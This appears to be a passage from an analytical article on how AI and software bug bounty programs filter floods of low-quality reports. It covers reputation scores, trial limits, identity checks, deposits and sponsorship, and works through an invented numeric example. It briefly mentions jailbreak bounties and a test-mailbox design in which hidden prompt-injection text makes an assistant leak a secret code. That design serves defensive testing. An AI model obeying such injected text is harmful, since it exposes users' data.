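HackerOne gives each researcher a score called Signal, which reflects how programs judged their reports over the last 365 days. A program can require a minimum from −1.0 to 7.0, and HackerOne's *Signal Requirements* warns that only a minority of active researchers score above 3.0. Researchers below a program's minimum can usually still send "trial reports." They get three across all programs, according to HackerOne's *Restricted from Submissions*. After the third, they have to wait up to 90 days unless one of their reports to any program proves good. GitHub promised newcomers up to four initial reports, so either HackerOne has since tightened its rule or GitHub described it loosely.

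| Organization | Without a good record | With a good record |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne | Three trial reports, then a pause of up to 90 days, wherever a program's minimum is out of reach | No such limit, and priority in sorting |
| Bugcrowd's managed bounties | For new accounts, one report awaiting review at a time and six a week | No such limit, and faster triage for the best |
| Node.js | No reports through HackerOne; message the security team on Slack | Normal submission with a Signal of 1.0 or more |
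| Anthropic's public bounty | Identity check and a working proof of concept | No stated advantage |

The Bugcrowd limits come from Bugcrowd's *Submission Limit*. According to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), the volunteer-supported software project first let newcomers keep submitting. After it received more than 30 reports in a month, many of them poor, it required a minimum Signal. On February 19, it stopped taking reports through HackerOne from people with no Signal.

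Anthropic's May 2026 rules set no minimum score, although any program on HackerOne can add one at any time. OpenAI runs its public bounties on Bugcrowd, so Bugcrowd's limits probably apply to them. Both companies select participants in their biological-jailbreak programs by application, which is stricter than any minimum score.

Identity checks make these records harder to escape. Without them, someone with a string of rejected reports can start again with a new account, and Bugcrowd says people were doing this. The record still belongs to a username, though, so a pseudonymous researcher with fifty accepted reports will get through the queue faster than a professor who signed up yesterday under their own name.

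Few programs rely on asking reporters whether they used AI. Curl began requiring an answer in May 2025 and warned that anyone who said yes would get follow-up questions to test their understanding, which gives people a reason to lie. GitHub welcomes AI-assisted research and asks instead that a person verify the result and send a working demonstration.

### What a record tells an engineer, and what a proof tells

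An invented example shows why a program might sort by record even when proof is better evidence. Suppose 20,000 reports arrive and 5 percent are valid. People with a good record sent 40 percent of the valid reports and 10 percent of the invalid ones. A reproduction that works when an engineer runs it comes with 90 percent of the valid reports and 5 percent of the invalid ones. (A demonstration can work and still show something that isn't a security problem.)

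| Reports with | Valid | Invalid | Chance that one is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 19,000 | 5% |
| A good record | 400 | 1,900 | 17% |
| A working reproduction | 900 | 950 | 49% |
| Both | 360 | 95 | 79% |

The last row assumes that among valid reports, and among invalid ones, people with a record are no more likely than others to attach a working reproduction. They probably are more likely to, and if so, the record would add less evidence that a report is valid once an engineer had run the reproduction.

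A report from a stranger who can demonstrate the flaw is therefore much more likely to be real than one from a known researcher who only describes it. A program that read only reports from people with a record would also miss 600 of the 1,000 real flaws, while one that read only reports with a working reproduction would miss 100.

Nobody can tell whether a report's reproduction steps work just by reading them, because a language model will write confident steps for any report. An engineer has to run them, while software can look up a reporter's record instantly. If each test takes half an hour, a team with 1,150 hours can test 2,300 of the 20,000 reports. Testing 2,300 at random would confirm about 104 real flaws, while testing the 2,300 from people with a record would confirm 360. Testing all 20,000 would confirm 900 but take 10,000 hours.

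So a program with too few hours has a sound reason to read known reporters' submissions first, but not to refuse everyone else's. Bugcrowd does roughly this with its "priority queue bypass," which moves reports from proven researchers ahead of others in a queue otherwise ordered by severity. Bugcrowd doesn't publish the score researchers need to qualify. If the program never clears its queue, an unknown reporter at the back is no better off than one who was refused.

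### Who gets shut out

These limits don't all burden the same people. A cap on open reports, like Apple's, hardly affects someone who has found one flaw, and neither does Bugcrowd's rule for new accounts. A minimum score with no trial reports stops that person completely, and an identity check can too.

This matters more for AI than for most software because ordinary users run into the flaws. The nurse who notices the dropped "not" isn't looking for bugs and may never report another. The platforms advise reporters to improve their scores by finding flaws elsewhere, but she can't do that. If she used one of her trial reports and the engineer couldn't reproduce the failure, the program might close the report as "informative," and HackerOne wouldn't give the trial back.

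A reporter's record in software security is also a poor guide to the quality of some AI reports. A pharmacist can judge a medication error better than most people with a high Signal, and a microbiologist can do the same for a model's laboratory instructions, but neither has any reason to have a high Signal.

HackerOne's unpaid disclosure programs remain open to everyone, and a good report to one of them restores all three trials. This helps a reporter only if the vendor has such a program, and Anthropic has closed its own. The nurse would write to Anthropic's email address for model problems anyway. Anthropic publishes no threshold for that address, so she couldn't tell whether the people reading it sort messages by sender.

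### Ways to make proof cheaper

In the invented example, a record helps a reporter only because each test takes half an hour. If software could run the tests, the team could confirm all 900 reproducible flaws without looking at anyone's history, and 540 of them would come from people without a record.

HackerOne has automated part of its triage. Lee reports that its AI agents now process close to half of all reports, mostly by closing obvious spam, duplicates and reports that don't apply. By the company's own measurements, the agents match or beat human analysts on these simple verdicts. If a researcher comments on a closed report, a human reviews it. HackerOne is still developing agents that reproduce flaws. Elastic, a software company that used to receive 600 to 850 reports a year, has also built an agent for the mechanical parts of triage.

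Automatic testing should work well for a model's flaws, since a script can send the same prompt hundreds of times, but someone still has to decide which answers count as failures.

Flags like Apple's could avoid that judgment for some prompt injections. A vendor could offer researchers a test mailbox containing a secret code. Anyone whose hidden text made the assistant send out the code would have proved the flaw, and software could check the code instantly. This wouldn't work for a jailbreak or a wrong summary, where the proof is the text itself.

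Structured forms like FLARE-AI's make reports easier to test, but on their own they do little to keep out junk, since a language model can easily fill in even a long form.

A refundable deposit would make mass submission expensive. Stenberg wished for something similar in 2025: "If we could, we would charge them for this waste of our time." The deposit would have to be large enough to make flooding the program unprofitable. Suppose a program pays $500 for a valid report and only 5 percent of a sender's reports are valid, so each report earns $25 on average. If the sender forfeits a $20 deposit on each invalid report, the average cost is $19 per report, and the sender still profits. With a $30 deposit, the average cost is $28.50, and the sender loses money.

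The nurse would risk a $30 deposit to do the vendor a favor. A program that kept deposits would also profit from every rejection, so it would do better to refund any honest attempt and give the other deposits to charity. Paying a deposit also usually reveals the sender's name. No large AI vendor appears to charge one.

Sponsorship by a known reporter may suit a one-time finder best. The student could show the newsletter to a researcher with a good Signal, who would repeat the test and vouch for the report. Sponsors would lose points for vouching for junk, so they would have a reason to check first. People without contacts in the field would still struggle to find a sponsor, unless a university or professional body offered the service.

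Anthropic's current bounty rules require whoever submits a report to be "the rightful author of the underlying work," so a sponsor couldn't send the student's text from their own account without asking Anthropic first. Alternatively, the sponsor could reproduce the flaw and write their own report that credits the student.
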